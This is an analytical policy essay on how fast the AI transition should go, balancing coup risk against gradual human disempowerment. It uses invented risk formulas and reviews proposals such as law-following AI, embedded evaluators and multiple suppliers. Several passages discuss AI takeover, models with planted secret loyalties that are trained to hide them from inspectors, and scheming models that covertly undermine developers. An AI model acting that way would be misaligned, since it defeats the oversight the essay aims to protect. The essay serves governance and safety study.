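If one company can't do much alone, several might agree to slow down together. Amodei's September plan had three steps. The first, letting outside evaluators work inside the company, was the only one Anthropic could take without anyone else's consent. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Parekh (2026) reports in *'All Together Now' in AI* that by the evening of the day Amodei published the plan, Altman, Musk and the head of Google DeepMind had all publicly welcomed the idea of slowing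 down. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had objected to such a slowdown two days earlier, and neither the US nor the Chinese government joined in.

Public support doesn't bind anyone, and a binding agreement might be illegal. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict output, so a pact to improve their models more slowly could look like a cartel. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally challenging and would need the government's support. But in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the large AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

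*How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026), a report for the American broadcaster NPR, describes a related fear among critics that a slowdown among the largest companies could consolidate their power just as many others are trying to catch up.

The critics would clearly be right if the agreement led to rules that also restricted smaller companies, such as a licence that only established developers could realistically obtain. They might be right even without such rules, although smaller companies should gain ground if only the largest slowed down. Parrack, for example, defines pacing as limiting research while continuing to deploy AI. The leaders could then move chips from research to serving customers, sign those customers to long contracts and take the revenue that smaller companies would need to catch up.

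So the effect of a slowdown depends on whether the leaders' advantage comes from better models or from more customers and chips. A slowdown makes a lead in models less valuable, because followers can match a model that hardly changes, but it may make a lead in customers and chips more valuable. The near tie in November suggests that a better model doesn't protect a company for long. If that is generally true, the critics' fear is reasonable.

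### National laws and national projects

A law can bind companies that would break a voluntary agreement. Amodei's November essay proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He would also let the government block a model before the company released it publicly or used it internally.

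Karpf thinks Amodei's September proposals all benefit Anthropic, and expects the company to revise them if they get in its way. He notes that Amodei wants the government to require every company to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Competitors would have to build those programs from scratch. OpenAI and Google can presumably afford that, so the burden would fall mainly on newcomers, though this doesn't make the testing unnecessary. Karpf would rely more on enforcement that the industry hasn't designed. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

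Amodei's position allows for this. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says that a federal law should mainly set a minimum, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that complying with the law should not protect a company from paying for harm it causes through carelessness. These provisions would spread the power to restrain AI companies among Congress, the states and the courts. But they might not help small companies, which would find it harder than Anthropic to follow fifty different sets of rules.

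The power to block models could itself concentrate power. Nobody has a reliable way to measure the danger of a new model, so officials would have to make judgement calls. An official who approved one company's model and blocked another's would be choosing which company led the field. Amodei wants a well-defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland sees huge problems with giving the government this power but prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the public interest against their own.

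Governments can also act without a new law. Parekh recalls that in June 2026 the American government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted access to OpenAI's. Both companies recovered, and by November they had the two leading models. But the episode showed how quickly a government could decide which models people could use.

Leicht expects American politicians to want to slow AI soon, whether or not China does the same. If nobody has prepared a good method by then, he thinks they will use a blunt one. They might shut down a laboratory or two, ban new models, or summon the chief executives and forbid self-improving AI. The worst outcome for people who favour rapid progress would be something close to nationalisation, with security officials deciding who may build and use AI. Leicht thinks this is most likely if AI advances so fast that politicians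 panic.

His argument gives premise 1 some indirect support. A moderate slowdown might preserve competition by making a government takeover of the industry seem unnecessary. A very fast transition might lead to a single national project even if several companies were equally advanced when it began.

The project could then go slowly. A government that controlled all frontier research would have no domestic rival, and it could wait years between models if it trusted its lead over other countries. Such control would also put the most capable AI under one chain of command, which is why Davidson and his co-authors think a single dominant project makes a coup significantly more likely. Slowing down would give the rest of society more time, but no other developer would have comparable AI to help it resist a coup.

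### Whether one country can slow down alone

One objection to national laws and projects is that other countries will carry on developing AI. Parrack examines this from the point of view of American national security. He assumes that pacing is good for safety and asks how much it would weaken the United States in its competition with China. He concludes that the loss would be tolerable, because the United States leads by a few months in research but by years in computing power, which is its main advantage.

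The United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and Parrack estimates that one leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as a comparable Chinese one. If both companies had equally capable AI, he estimates that the American one would do research only about 1.9 times as fast, because some work can't be done in parallel. An American company that had used its entire lead to make its systems safe could therefore still keep pace with its Chinese rival. It would need only about 29% (1/3.5) of its computing power to match the rival's total.

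Computing power also determines how much AI a country can run. On a scale where China's total is 1, America's is 9. If China used half of its total for research and the United States matched that amount, China would have 0.5 left and the United States 8.5, or 17 times as much. Even if their models were equally good, the United States could run far more copies in its economy and armed forces.

Parrack also doubts that going as fast as possible saves much time. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026, and it had to notify more than a hundred organisations about misbehaving AI agents. A slower pace might avoid some of these setbacks. It would also give American companies time to protect their models from theft, which could erase a lead of a few months at once.

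The argument relies on America keeping its advantage in chips, and Parrack discusses what would happen if export controls failed. He also considers what would happen if China pooled its computing power while American companies kept theirs separate. If four American companies each had a quarter of the national total, each would still have 2.25 times as much as all of China, compared with nine times for America as a whole. That advantage would shrink further if there were more companies or if they shared the total unequally. A government worried about this would be tempted to merge the companies' efforts into a single national project, which would make a coup more likely.

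If Parrack is right, there is another reason to doubt Premise 1. The United States could accept a slow transition because it would remain far more powerful than China throughout. Several companies would be near the frontier, but the United States might have nine times as much AI at work as its closest rival. The existing balance of power would survive, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord expect, but that balance is already very uneven in chips.

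An international deal could limit that inequality or make it permanent. Lifland thinks safety requires many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so he concludes that the two countries probably have to slow down together. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing. Amodei rejects a pause because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. He would cooperate with China on safety while continuing to restrict its access to chips.

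A deal might protect its signatories from each other and still exclude everyone else. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, recognises five states as nuclear powers and commits its other members not to acquire nuclear weapons. If the United States and China agreed to limit frontier AI and to stop third countries from developing it, the transition could be very slow and have only two actors. India or France might object that the limits came just in time to stop them from competing. According to one published comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, slowing AI will work only internationally, and doing it badly could make things worse.

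Any of these arrangements might also end before the transition does. A cap on research doesn't stop companies or countries from buying chips. If they bought chips for three years and used them only to serve customers, they could switch a large reserve of computing power to research as soon as the cap was lifted. The slow transition would then become a fast one, and whoever had the most chips would probably lead it. Leicht similarly thinks a complete pause would be a blunder if it meant resuming later in a worse position. Raising the cap gradually would reduce the danger, but only if some authority lasted long enough to do it and could refuse the strongest developers when they asked to go first.

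## How to find the best pace when both risks count

If a longer transition makes a seizure of power less likely and gradual disempowerment more likely, the best pace is the one with the smallest combined harm. Finding it would require knowing how each risk changes with the length of the transition and how bad each outcome would be. Nobody has measured any of this, but a calculation with made-up numbers helps show which facts matter most.

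### A worked example

Let T be the length of the transition in years, and suppose that

risk of a seizure of power = 0.30 × exp(−T/5)

risk of gradual disempowerment = 1 − exp(−0.01 × T)

where exp is the exponential function. Both formulas, and every number in them, are pure invention. A seizure of power has a 30% chance in an instantaneous transition, and each extra year cuts that chance by about a fifth. Disempowerment starts at zero, and each year brings a chance of roughly 1% that people lose their influence for good. The table adds the two risks together. Because of rounding, some rows don't sum exactly.

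| Length of transition | Seizure of power | Gradual disempowerment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 24.6% | 1.0% | 25.6% |
| 2 years | 20.1% | 2.0% | 22.1% |
| 5 years | 11.0% | 4.9% | 15.9% |
| 9.4 years | 4.6% | 9.0% | 13.5% |
| 20 years | 0.5% | 18.1% | 18.7% |
| 30 years | 0.1% | 25.9% | 26.0% |

A one-year transition and a thirty-year one are about equally dangerous, but nearly all the danger comes from a coup in the short one and from disempowerment in the long one.

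The total is smallest where the fall in one risk exactly cancels the rise in the other. Differentiating each formula gives the rate at which that risk changes, and the two rates are equal when

0.06 × exp(−T/5) = 0.01 × exp(−0.01 × T)

Dividing both sides by 0.01 × exp(−T/5) leaves 6 = exp(0.19 × T), so T = ln 6 ÷ 0.19, or about 9.4 years. Simply adding the two risks double-counts worlds that suffer both outcomes. Counting those worlds once, and treating the risks as independent, shortens the best length only to 9.2 years.

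The total also changes little near its minimum. Any length between about six and a half and thirteen years keeps it within one point of its lowest value, so a planner with these curves would not need to hit the target exactly.

Adding the two risks treats the two outcomes as equally bad. If disempowerment is w times as bad as a seizure of power, the best transition length is ln(6/w) ÷ 0.19 years. Someone who thinks disempowerment is half as bad should prefer a transition of about 13 years, and someone who thinks it is twice as bad should prefer just under six.

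Slowing down has its own risks, for example if it puts all frontier research under one government. Suppose the transition would take two years if nobody intervened. Stretching it to 9.4 years would remove about 8.5 points of risk, so it lowers total risk only if enforcing the slower pace adds less than that. If enforcement added one point for every year beyond the second, the best length would drop to about 5.6 years, and the net reduction in risk would be only about three points.

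The measures under discussion in late 2026 would cover only a small part of that distance. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day waiting period would delay superintelligence by about four months. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that a cap of 15% on the share of computing power that companies use to make AI more capable would delay an intelligence explosion by a year if the cap began in January 2027. They think a year is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up something more durable. Even if the whole delay lengthened a two-year transition, the total risk in the example would fall by about 1 point with the waiting period and 2.7 points with the cap. We can judge steps of this size without knowing which pace minimizes the total risk, as long as we know whether the total falls as the transition gets longer than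 its current course, and whether the measure itself adds less risk than it removes.

### When no middle length is best

The combined risk is lowest near nine years only because the risk of disempowerment rises with time, slowly at first. If new laws and institutions restored people's influence faster than competition eroded it, both risks would fall as the transition lengthened, and the slowest possible transition would be the safest. Only the drawbacks of waiting could then justify a faster one.

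At the other extreme, the risk of disempowerment might rise so steeply that extra time never helps. In the example, the risk of a seizure of power initially falls at a rate of 6 percentage points per year. If the yearly chance of disempowerment were 6% instead of 1%, the first extra months would do at least as much harm as good and later ones would do more harm than good, so the fastest transition would be best.

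Real curves might also have steps. Suppose the risk of a seizure stayed at 30% for any transition shorter than three years, because courts and legislatures couldn't respond sooner, and fell quickly for longer ones. Slowing from one year to two would add some disempowerment without reducing the risk of a seizure, while slowing to five years could be well worth it. A government that tried a small slowdown and saw no benefit might wrongly conclude that a larger one would fail too.

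### What is known about the curves

The most direct evidence is informed guesswork. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, a self-described rough research note, ranks the problems that a slower takeoff would help most. A slower takeoff would give institutions more warning and make them more likely to have trustworthy AI to help find solutions. This should help most with problems that nearly everyone would want to solve if they saw them coming. The ranking therefore starts with catastrophes such as pandemics and great-power wars, followed by concentration of power, then damage to society's ability to work out what is true, and finally the corruption of human values.

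The ranking does not list gradual disempowerment as a single problem, but the cultural changes that Kulveit and colleagues describe are closest to its last two entries. That fits part of the argument for a trade-off, since extra time would do more to prevent a coup than to prevent cultural drift. But the list ranks problems by how much a slower takeoff helps, and it helps somewhat even with the last one. If the same is true of disempowerment as a whole, its curve slopes downwards and there is no optimum in the middle.

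The reason for the ranking leaves some doubt about this. Almost nobody wants a coup, but many people profit from replacing workers with AI, at least for a while. If how well people use extra time depends on their motivation, they may waste much of it when the danger is disempowerment.

Two researchers also roughly estimated, for the note, the chance that fewer than 20 people end up controlling nearly all the world's resources. They compared worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 2035 and 2045, and assumed that AI itself doesn't take over. One of them guessed how likely each country was to get a decisive lead, and how likely extreme concentration would be if it did. Multiplying those guesses gives the following table.

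| AI research fully automated by | Concentration through a coup in a dominant United States | Concentration under a dominant China | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 85% × 22% = 18.7% | 10% × 50% = 5% | 23.7% |
| 2035 | 55% × 10% = 5.5% | 30% × 50% = 15% | 20.5% |
| 2045 | 35% × 7% = 2.5% | 50% × 50% = 25% | 27.5% |

The American column falls steeply, much like the seizure curve in the worked example. The total rises again after 2035 because China becomes more likely to lead, and the estimate gives Chinese dominance a 50% chance of ending in extreme concentration. So the middle date comes out safest even though the calculation leaves out gradual disempowerment. The result depends heavily on the 50% guess about China. If the chance were 10%, the totals would be roughly 20%, 8.5% and 7.5%, and the latest date would be safest.

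They also estimated the chance that people, after avoiding the other disasters, fail to reflect well on their values or to combine different values fairly, which comes closer to cultural drift. One researcher put this at 50% for 2027, 45% for 2035 and 60% for 2045, and was more worried about AI changing people's values in the longest scenario. The other's figures were about 66%, 58% and 60%. Both thought this risk was lowest for 2035, but only the first thought it would be much higher for 2045.

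These estimates are for when AI research becomes automated, and a later date doesn't necessarily mean a longer transition. Forethought gives two reasons to expect later dates and longer transitions to go together. If AI is hard to improve, progress will be slow both before and after that point. The fastest feedback loop, in which AI improves its own software, will also probably be automated before the slower ones that involve designing and making chips. Neither reason applies to a transition that a government has slowed on purpose. The researchers also say they could easily have favoured the shortest timeline if they had made the estimates on a different day.

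An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum about takeoff speeds and bad outcomes, which deals mostly with misaligned AI, reaches a similarly cautious conclusion, that a slow takeoff is probably safer overall but not in every respect. Developers who move in small steps can test each system before building a stronger one, and a small project is less likely to get far ahead before outsiders can intervene. But many small steps, each with a small risk, can add up to as much danger as one large step. People are also better at stopping to think before a single dramatic event, and a slow takeoff might never include one. Physicists, for example, checked whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and whether the particle collider at CERN could destroy the world, before anyone went ahead.

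The essay also argues that a society dependent on AI would probably be unwilling to cut back on it. It covers coups only briefly, and its evidence about disempowerment comes from a few historical comparisons. It therefore supports the general idea that taking more time has both benefits and drawbacks, but it doesn't indicate how long a transition should last.

### How bad each outcome would be

Even if both risk curves were known exactly, people would have to decide how much weight to give each outcome, which depends partly on how long the damage would last. Suppose rule by one person and gradual disempowerment are equally bad while they last, but 80% of seizures of power would be permanent, compared with 40% of gradual losses. If temporary losses count for little, disempowerment then has half the weight of a seizure, and the best transition in the worked example lasts about 13 years.

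A coup would probably be harder to undo than gradual disempowerment, which might leave courts and elections for people to revive. But gradual disempowerment can also become irreversible without people noticing.

Permanent rule by a small group could do damage beyond the harm to the people it rules. *The value of moral diversity* argues that a range of values among those in power has advantages. People with different values can trade, each giving up what matters less to them for what matters more, and can challenge one another's moral mistakes. A dictator might have good values, but if he didn't, nobody else would have the power to bargain with him.

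This advantage of shared power is less certain when AI can persuade people of almost anything. Competing groups might use it to spread whatever beliefs served them, and public debate would then no longer help people discover their mistakes. A wise ruler could, in principle, protect honest debate better than those groups would, but relying on this means assuming that whoever wins a contest for total power will be wise.

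Gradual disempowerment could nevertheless be worse than a dictatorship if no human ended up in charge. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud warns that civilisation could head towards outcomes that nobody wants, such as growth for its own sake, even if each AI system is aligned to particular people. A dictator would at least pursue something a human wants. Someone who finds Duvenaud's scenario likely might worry more about disempowerment than a coup and favour a shorter transition. Someone who agrees with Davidson that slow drift would usually leave some people in charge might do the opposite.

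### Misaligned AI

So far the example has left out the risk that AI itself takes control. Suppose this risk is 0.20 × exp(−T/10), which starts at 20% and falls more slowly than the risk of a coup. These numbers are invented too. Including this risk raises the best length from 9.4 years to about 14, because a longer transition now also makes it less likely that AI takes control.

How far it moves depends on how bad an AI takeover would be compared with a human one. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson leans towards thinking a human takeover would be worse. Evolution often favoured selfishness and cruelty in people, whereas developers try to reward AI for being kind and honest, and can watch its behaviour much more closely. People who seize power might also be sadistic or vengeful, which he thinks is less likely in AI.

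One objection to his view is that an AI that took over must have had training that went badly wrong. He replies that training might give an AI fairly good values even if it fails to make the AI accept human control. He is less confident about future systems, because developers may train them mostly on automated tasks that reward productivity. If such systems took over, they might use much of the future for things that have no value to people.

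According to a comment on the LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, several people had already considered which takeover would be worse and concluded that a human takeover would probably be better. This disagreement has a limited effect on the best pace in the example, because more time reduces both risks. Halving the weight on an AI takeover shortens the best transition from about 14 years to just under 12, which is still longer than it would be if misalignment posed no risk.

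How bad a coup would be compared with an AI takeover matters more if one could prevent the other. Suppose a coup would destroy a tenth of the future's value and an AI takeover would destroy all of it. If a coup prevented an AI takeover by ending the race between developers, it would be the better outcome whenever the AI takeover was more than 10% likely. But an attempted coup could also make an AI takeover more likely. The plotters would have to trust AI to carry out the coup, and most of the people who could supervise the AI would oppose them. They might also train it to hide its loyalties from inspectors, which would help a misaligned system hide its own goals. A fast transition that led to an attempted coup would therefore not be a safe way to avoid misalignment.

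### The cost of delayed benefits

Waiting also delays the benefits of advanced AI, and some people will die before receiving them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He counts only the interests of people already alive, and assumes that without superintelligence they will live another 40 years on average. If it goes well, he assumes it will keep their risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old today, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. On these assumptions, launching it immediately increases their life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone exceeds 97%, because even 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years.

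The same assumptions make waiting worthwhile only if safety research reduces the danger fast enough. His formula for the best wait, in years, is

ln[p × (m + r) ÷ (m − n)] ÷ r

where p is the chance of catastrophe if launch happens now, m is the yearly death rate before launch (0.025), n is the rate afterwards (about 0.0007), and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the danger. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once.

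If the initial chance of catastrophe is 50% and safety research removes 1% of the danger each year, people gain too little from waiting, so the best choice under the formula is to launch immediately. With the same initial risk, the best wait is about 7.3 years if research removes 20% a year. At 90% a year, the wait falls to 1.7 years because research quickly removes most of the danger.

Bostrom's formula has no term for gradual disempowerment or power concentration. The catastrophe in his model is human extinction caused by AI. He mentions coups and power concentration only when he lists ways a pause could backfire. For example, a pause with an exemption for national security could move AI work into the military and make a coup more likely.

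Adding these risks to the model would take more than another number, because the model measures outcomes in quality-adjusted years of life. If a successful launch led to a dictatorship in which people lived 1,400 years, each half as good as a year today, the acceptable risk of extinction would drop from 97% to about 94%. Losing all political power would hardly affect the calculation as long as people stayed alive. Anyone who thinks freedom matters in itself would need to count it separately.

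The worked example can instead include the harm of waiting. Suppose each extra year of transition loses 2.5 points, the yearly death rate that Bostrom uses, and that a coup and disempowerment would each be as bad for people as dying. The best length then falls from 9.4 years to 2.7, even without misaligned AI. If people think life under a dictator is better than death, the best length is even shorter.

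This probably overstates the harm of a slow transition, because AI could produce many medical advances before the transition ended. It also depends on counting only people now alive. If future generations count equally, a delay of a few years does very little harm compared with a permanent loss, and the best length is again close to nine years. Bostrom cites earlier work in which he showed that, from that point of view, even very long delays can be best if they make an existential catastrophe less likely. So the choice of whose interests to count can change the answer more than doubling or halving the weight on disempowerment does.

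Even people alive today would not all choose the same pace. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. But the old, the sick and the poor might also be the first to suffer under a regime that no longer needed anyone's work.

Forethought identifies another risk of delay. The years before superintelligence may be unusually dangerous, because AI could help people make biological weapons and rival powers might fight over who will lead. If each of those years adds to the risk of catastrophe, a shorter period is safer. But the researchers gave this little weight. Their estimates of the chance of avoiding such catastrophes fell only slightly between the 2027 and 2045 scenarios, from 97% to 95% in one case and from 98.5% to 95.5% in the other.

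### A pace that varies by stage

The transition can go faster at some stages and slower at others, which a single figure for its length doesn't show. A fuller version of Bostrom's model therefore separates the time before advanced AI exists from a pause before its wide deployment. He sums up the resulting advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to move fastest just after developers have built the system, because they can then study it directly and use it to help them. Progress would be very rapid for weeks or months, fast for about another year, and slower after that. The best plan is often to pause for a few months to a few years once the system is built, and in some of his scenarios it is also best to speed up beforehand.

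The advice looks riskier once coups are considered, because a few people would have exclusive access to the world's most capable system during such a pause. Suppose each year of the pause carries a 5% chance of a coup, and a coup is as bad as death. If the initial danger is 50% and research removes 20% of it each year, the best wait in Bostrom's simpler formula falls from 7.3 years to about 3.1. The danger of a coup therefore shortens the ideal pause here, although it favours a longer transition in the worked example. A long transition helps against coups if outsiders catch up or learn to defend themselves in the meantime, and they may do neither while one company keeps the best system to itself.

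Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use up its lead on extra precautions, partly because such a pause ends on its own when a rival catches up. That limits how long the developer has exclusive access. It also means the pause can last only as long as the lead, which is a few months.

Amodei also wants the pace to vary, but he would slow down sooner. He thinks AI has reached the "most treacherous stretch of the journey". In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei would let a qualified agency substantially lengthen the waiting period in his proposed law. Regulators could then adjust the pace as they learned about each generation of models, instead of choosing one speed for the whole transition.

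The worked example shows why this could help. Suppose all the risk of a seizure arises in one critical stage, such as the automation of AI research, which takes up a fifth of the transition. At a uniform pace, a transition of 9.4 years would then include just under two years in that stage and have a total risk of 13.5%. If society could get through everything else in two years, it would do best to spend about three and a half years in the critical stage. The whole transition would then take five and a half years, and the total risk would fall to about 6%.

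This result depends on the dangers arising at different times. If people lose most of their influence during the same critical stage, lengthening that stage no longer avoids the trade-off. Hurrying the rest of the transition could also do harm that the example leaves out, since people would have less time to find new work or pass new laws. And someone would have to recognise the critical stage when it began.

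AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a much longer slow stage. The group thinks superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, and its "Plan A" has governments delay it until 2040. Co-author Thomas Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. In the worked example, that change would cut the total from about 26% to just under 14%.

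But the example assumes that slowing the frontier also slows everything else, and in Plan A it doesn't. By the mid-2030s in that scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid work. The plan gives researchers many years to solve alignment and spreads the technology among dozens of companies, which should make it harder for one of them to seize power. It also leaves people dependent for several years on an economy that hardly needs their labour. Whether those years are dangerous depends on whether people can still govern that economy, and the number of years doesn't measure that.

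A variable pace would ideally respond to evidence about all of these risks. Bostrom's model of safety testing does this for extinction risk. In the model, developers run a new test each time their work has cut the danger by another 20%, then launch sooner if systems keep passing and later if they keep failing. Even fairly weak tests improve the expected outcome. A comparable rule for the risks of lost power might lengthen the waiting period if one developer's lead were growing, and slow the use of AI in government if officials were losing the ability to overrule it. If the two signs pointed to different remedies, regulators could slow research and adoption by different amounts.

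Such a rule would give someone discretion over the timetable. Bostrom describes how decision-makers could keep finding reasons to postpone a launch. Competition would probably prevent this if there were several developers, so he worries more about a single dominant actor or an international body with broad control over timing. A government whose officials already had the best AI could use the same discretion to keep it from everyone else.

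## Measures meant to lower both risks

The power to adjust the pace would be less dangerous in a country that was already hard to take over and still depended on its people. Several measures aim at one or both of these conditions, and governments could adopt them whatever the pace of the transition. Researchers who worry about coups want to stop a few people from controlling the best AI, while Kulveit and colleagues want to stop institutions from running without people. A measure that serves one aim can do nothing for the other, or work against it. Each measure is therefore worth assessing for its effect on both the risk of a seizure of power and the risk of a gradual loss of influence.

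### AI that obeys the law

A constitution would not protect people from a president who could order an army of robots to surround the legislature, unless the robots' developers had trained them to refuse. Forethought therefore recommends rules on what AI may help people do. Developers would write these rules into model specs, the documents that describe how a model should behave and guide its training, and governments and AI companies would put them into contracts. AI systems would follow the law and refuse to help anyone plant a secret loyalty in an AI system, and those working for the government would not serve any party's interests. No single person would command enough military AI for a coup. Orders to large groups of robots would pass through several human officers or need several senior officials' approval, and a court might be able to veto them.

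*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates a proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues that AI agents should refuse illegal acts even when those acts would benefit the people they work for. The proposal draws on the law of agency, which has long governed people who act on behalf of others. It assumes that these people always have their own duty to obey the law, so an accountant who falsifies records on a client's orders is still guilty. Without that duty, clients could profit from crimes and leave other people to bear the harm.

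In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)*, Davidson explains why such rules have to come early. He expects governments and companies to hand much of their work to AI before progress becomes very fast, and they will then have to decide whom the AI serves. If it follows the law and the organisation's rules, and reports suspicious requests to several powerful people, checks and balances will already be working when progress speeds up. Davidson thinks such AI might resist misuse better than human staff because it would be harder to intimidate.

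If Davidson is right, the order of events may matter more than how long the transition takes. A ten-year transition in which ministries adopted AI loyal to the president in year three could be more dangerous than a four-year one in which law-following AI came first. He also expects the danger of a coup to emerge and be resolved within a single four-year term, so voters might not get a chance to correct a mistake.

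Obeying the law does not prevent harms that the law fails to cover. Forethought notes that planting a secret loyalty in an AI system might not be illegal, so rules would have to forbid it separately. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that some actions are harmless when people take them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. For example, a citizen may write to a legislator, but if one person's million AI agents each did so every hour, other citizens' letters would go unread.

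AI might also find gaps in the law that nobody else sees. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes a thought experiment in which someone gives an AI all the world's laws and financial information and tells it to make as much money as it legally can. The AI would likely find a series of new loopholes, some too complicated for people to notice. According to the paper, the threat of penalties would probably fail in such a case, and it is an open question whether researchers can build AI that treats the law as binding in itself.

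AI also needs a way to interpret laws that are unclear. Forethought considers three and finds a danger in each. AI could follow the intentions of whoever wrote the rule, but the writer might have intentions that nobody else knew about. It could defer to a committee, as people defer to a court, but then the committee could stage a coup. If a supreme court today claimed the powers of the legislature and the president, the army would probably ignore it, whereas AI that always deferred to the court would obey. Or AI could interpret the text itself, but it might then accept a loophole that the drafters never imagined. Forethought most confidently recommends testing rules and models on an enormous number of unusual cases, including absurd ones, before relying on them.

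Even perfectly law-abiding AI would do little to prevent gradual disempowerment, because replacing people, such as an insurer's claims handlers, is usually legal. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a future in which AI drafts and interprets legislation so complex that citizens can't understand it without AI. In that future, AI could obey the law while people had little say in what the law required.

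Law-following AI might even speed up gradual disempowerment. Fear of a coup is a good reason to keep human officials and soldiers, and AI that reliably refused illegal orders would weaken that reason. A government could then automate its ministries sooner and feel justified in doing so.

### Auditors and outside evaluators

A rule against secret loyalties is useful only if somebody can find them. Forethought recommends audits in which investigators look for hidden objectives in a model. The investigators would need access to the model's internal workings and training data. Ideally they would also see the training code and the record of every change to it, because planting a loyalty may require unusual techniques that are easier to spot with full details of the training. Forethought would prefer independent auditors, but if a company refused them full access, its own staff could do the deeper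 audit while outsiders did a more limited one.

In his September essay, Amodei proposed giving embedded outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, so that they could check a company's safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company has begun giving such access to a team from METR and is also working with SecureBio and Accenture.

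The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than a hundred signatories, lists conditions for credible embedded evaluation. Under these conditions, AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to what they find. Each company should admit several organisations and let them say where they disagree, and evaluators should have full editorial control over their reports. Because of the redactions at Anthropic, readers had to take much of METR's judgement on trust, though METR could disclose whether its findings depended on the missing evidence.

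Other companies have not gone as far. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but says the agreements give them less than the employee-level access that Altman promised in September.

Nothing yet requires a company to keep its evaluators. In late September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026) describes it as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as instructions to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Amodei's proposed law would make such evaluators compulsory.

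Davidson's interviewer raised the most worrying possibility, that a chief executive might cut off access just before building a model capable of helping with a coup. Davidson agreed that this was a tricky problem, but he doubts that anyone is planning an AI-enabled coup today. He expects leaders to gain control bit by bit, removing whatever slows down their work that month. If safeguards are little trouble and colleagues think them sensible, a leader may never bother to remove them, and so may never get close enough to a coup to be tempted. This is plausible for someone who drifts towards power. Such safeguards would give much less protection against someone who already wants it, so a law would be better than a promise.

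Embedded evaluators may be looking for scheming, in which AI models covertly undermine their developers, rather than for coups. Scheming is the subject of Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Some of the same work would help against coups, because a model with a hidden loyalty to a chief executive would behave much like one with a hidden goal of its own. But someone investigating a possible coup would also ask who in the company can use its best models, what they use them for, and who can change the rules. Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions.

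Evaluators inside an AI company see little of what its customers do, so they can't tell whether people are losing influence over banks or ministries. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring this influence separately. Statisticians could record AI's share of GDP separately from labour's and capital's, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the share of popular culture still created by people. They could also track the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether people can understand it. An inspector in a tax office who recorded how often officials overruled their AI would be the nearest equivalent to an embedded evaluator.

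### Several suppliers and shared access

Forethought recommends that armies buy AI systems from several suppliers, so that no single supplier could stage a coup by corrupting its own products. Suppose, for illustration, that each supplier has a 10% chance of having built a secret loyalty into its robots. An army with one supplier faces a 10% chance that its robots could turn against the country. If it divides its orders equally among four independent suppliers, the chance that at least three are corrupt is only 0.4%, and those three would still have to cooperate. But the chance that at least one is corrupt rises to 34%. Four suppliers therefore make a coup much less likely if it requires most of the robots, but more likely if a quarter of them is enough.

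Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, which gives some reason to worry about the second case. Unlike the soldiers Singh describes, robots trained to defend the constitution wouldn't wait to see who was winning, so buying from several suppliers should work best together with law-following AI. The suppliers must also be independent in their use of AI, because if all four designed their robots with one company's model, a loyalty hidden in that model could spread to the whole army.

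Sharing the best AI is meant to prevent exclusive access. The difficulty is that wider access to dangerous abilities also helps terrorists and hostile states. Forethought's solution is to share different abilities with different people:

- Several government bodies would oversee AI that can develop weapons, but few people would be able to use it.
- People who protect critical computer systems would get AI with strong hacking skills before anyone else.
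- Employees and auditors would share access to AI that does AI research, so that nobody could use it to create a loyalty that the others couldn't detect.
- AI that gives strategic advice would be public wherever possible. Otherwise, trusted outsiders, including legislators from several parties, would get the same access as the head of state and the company's executives.

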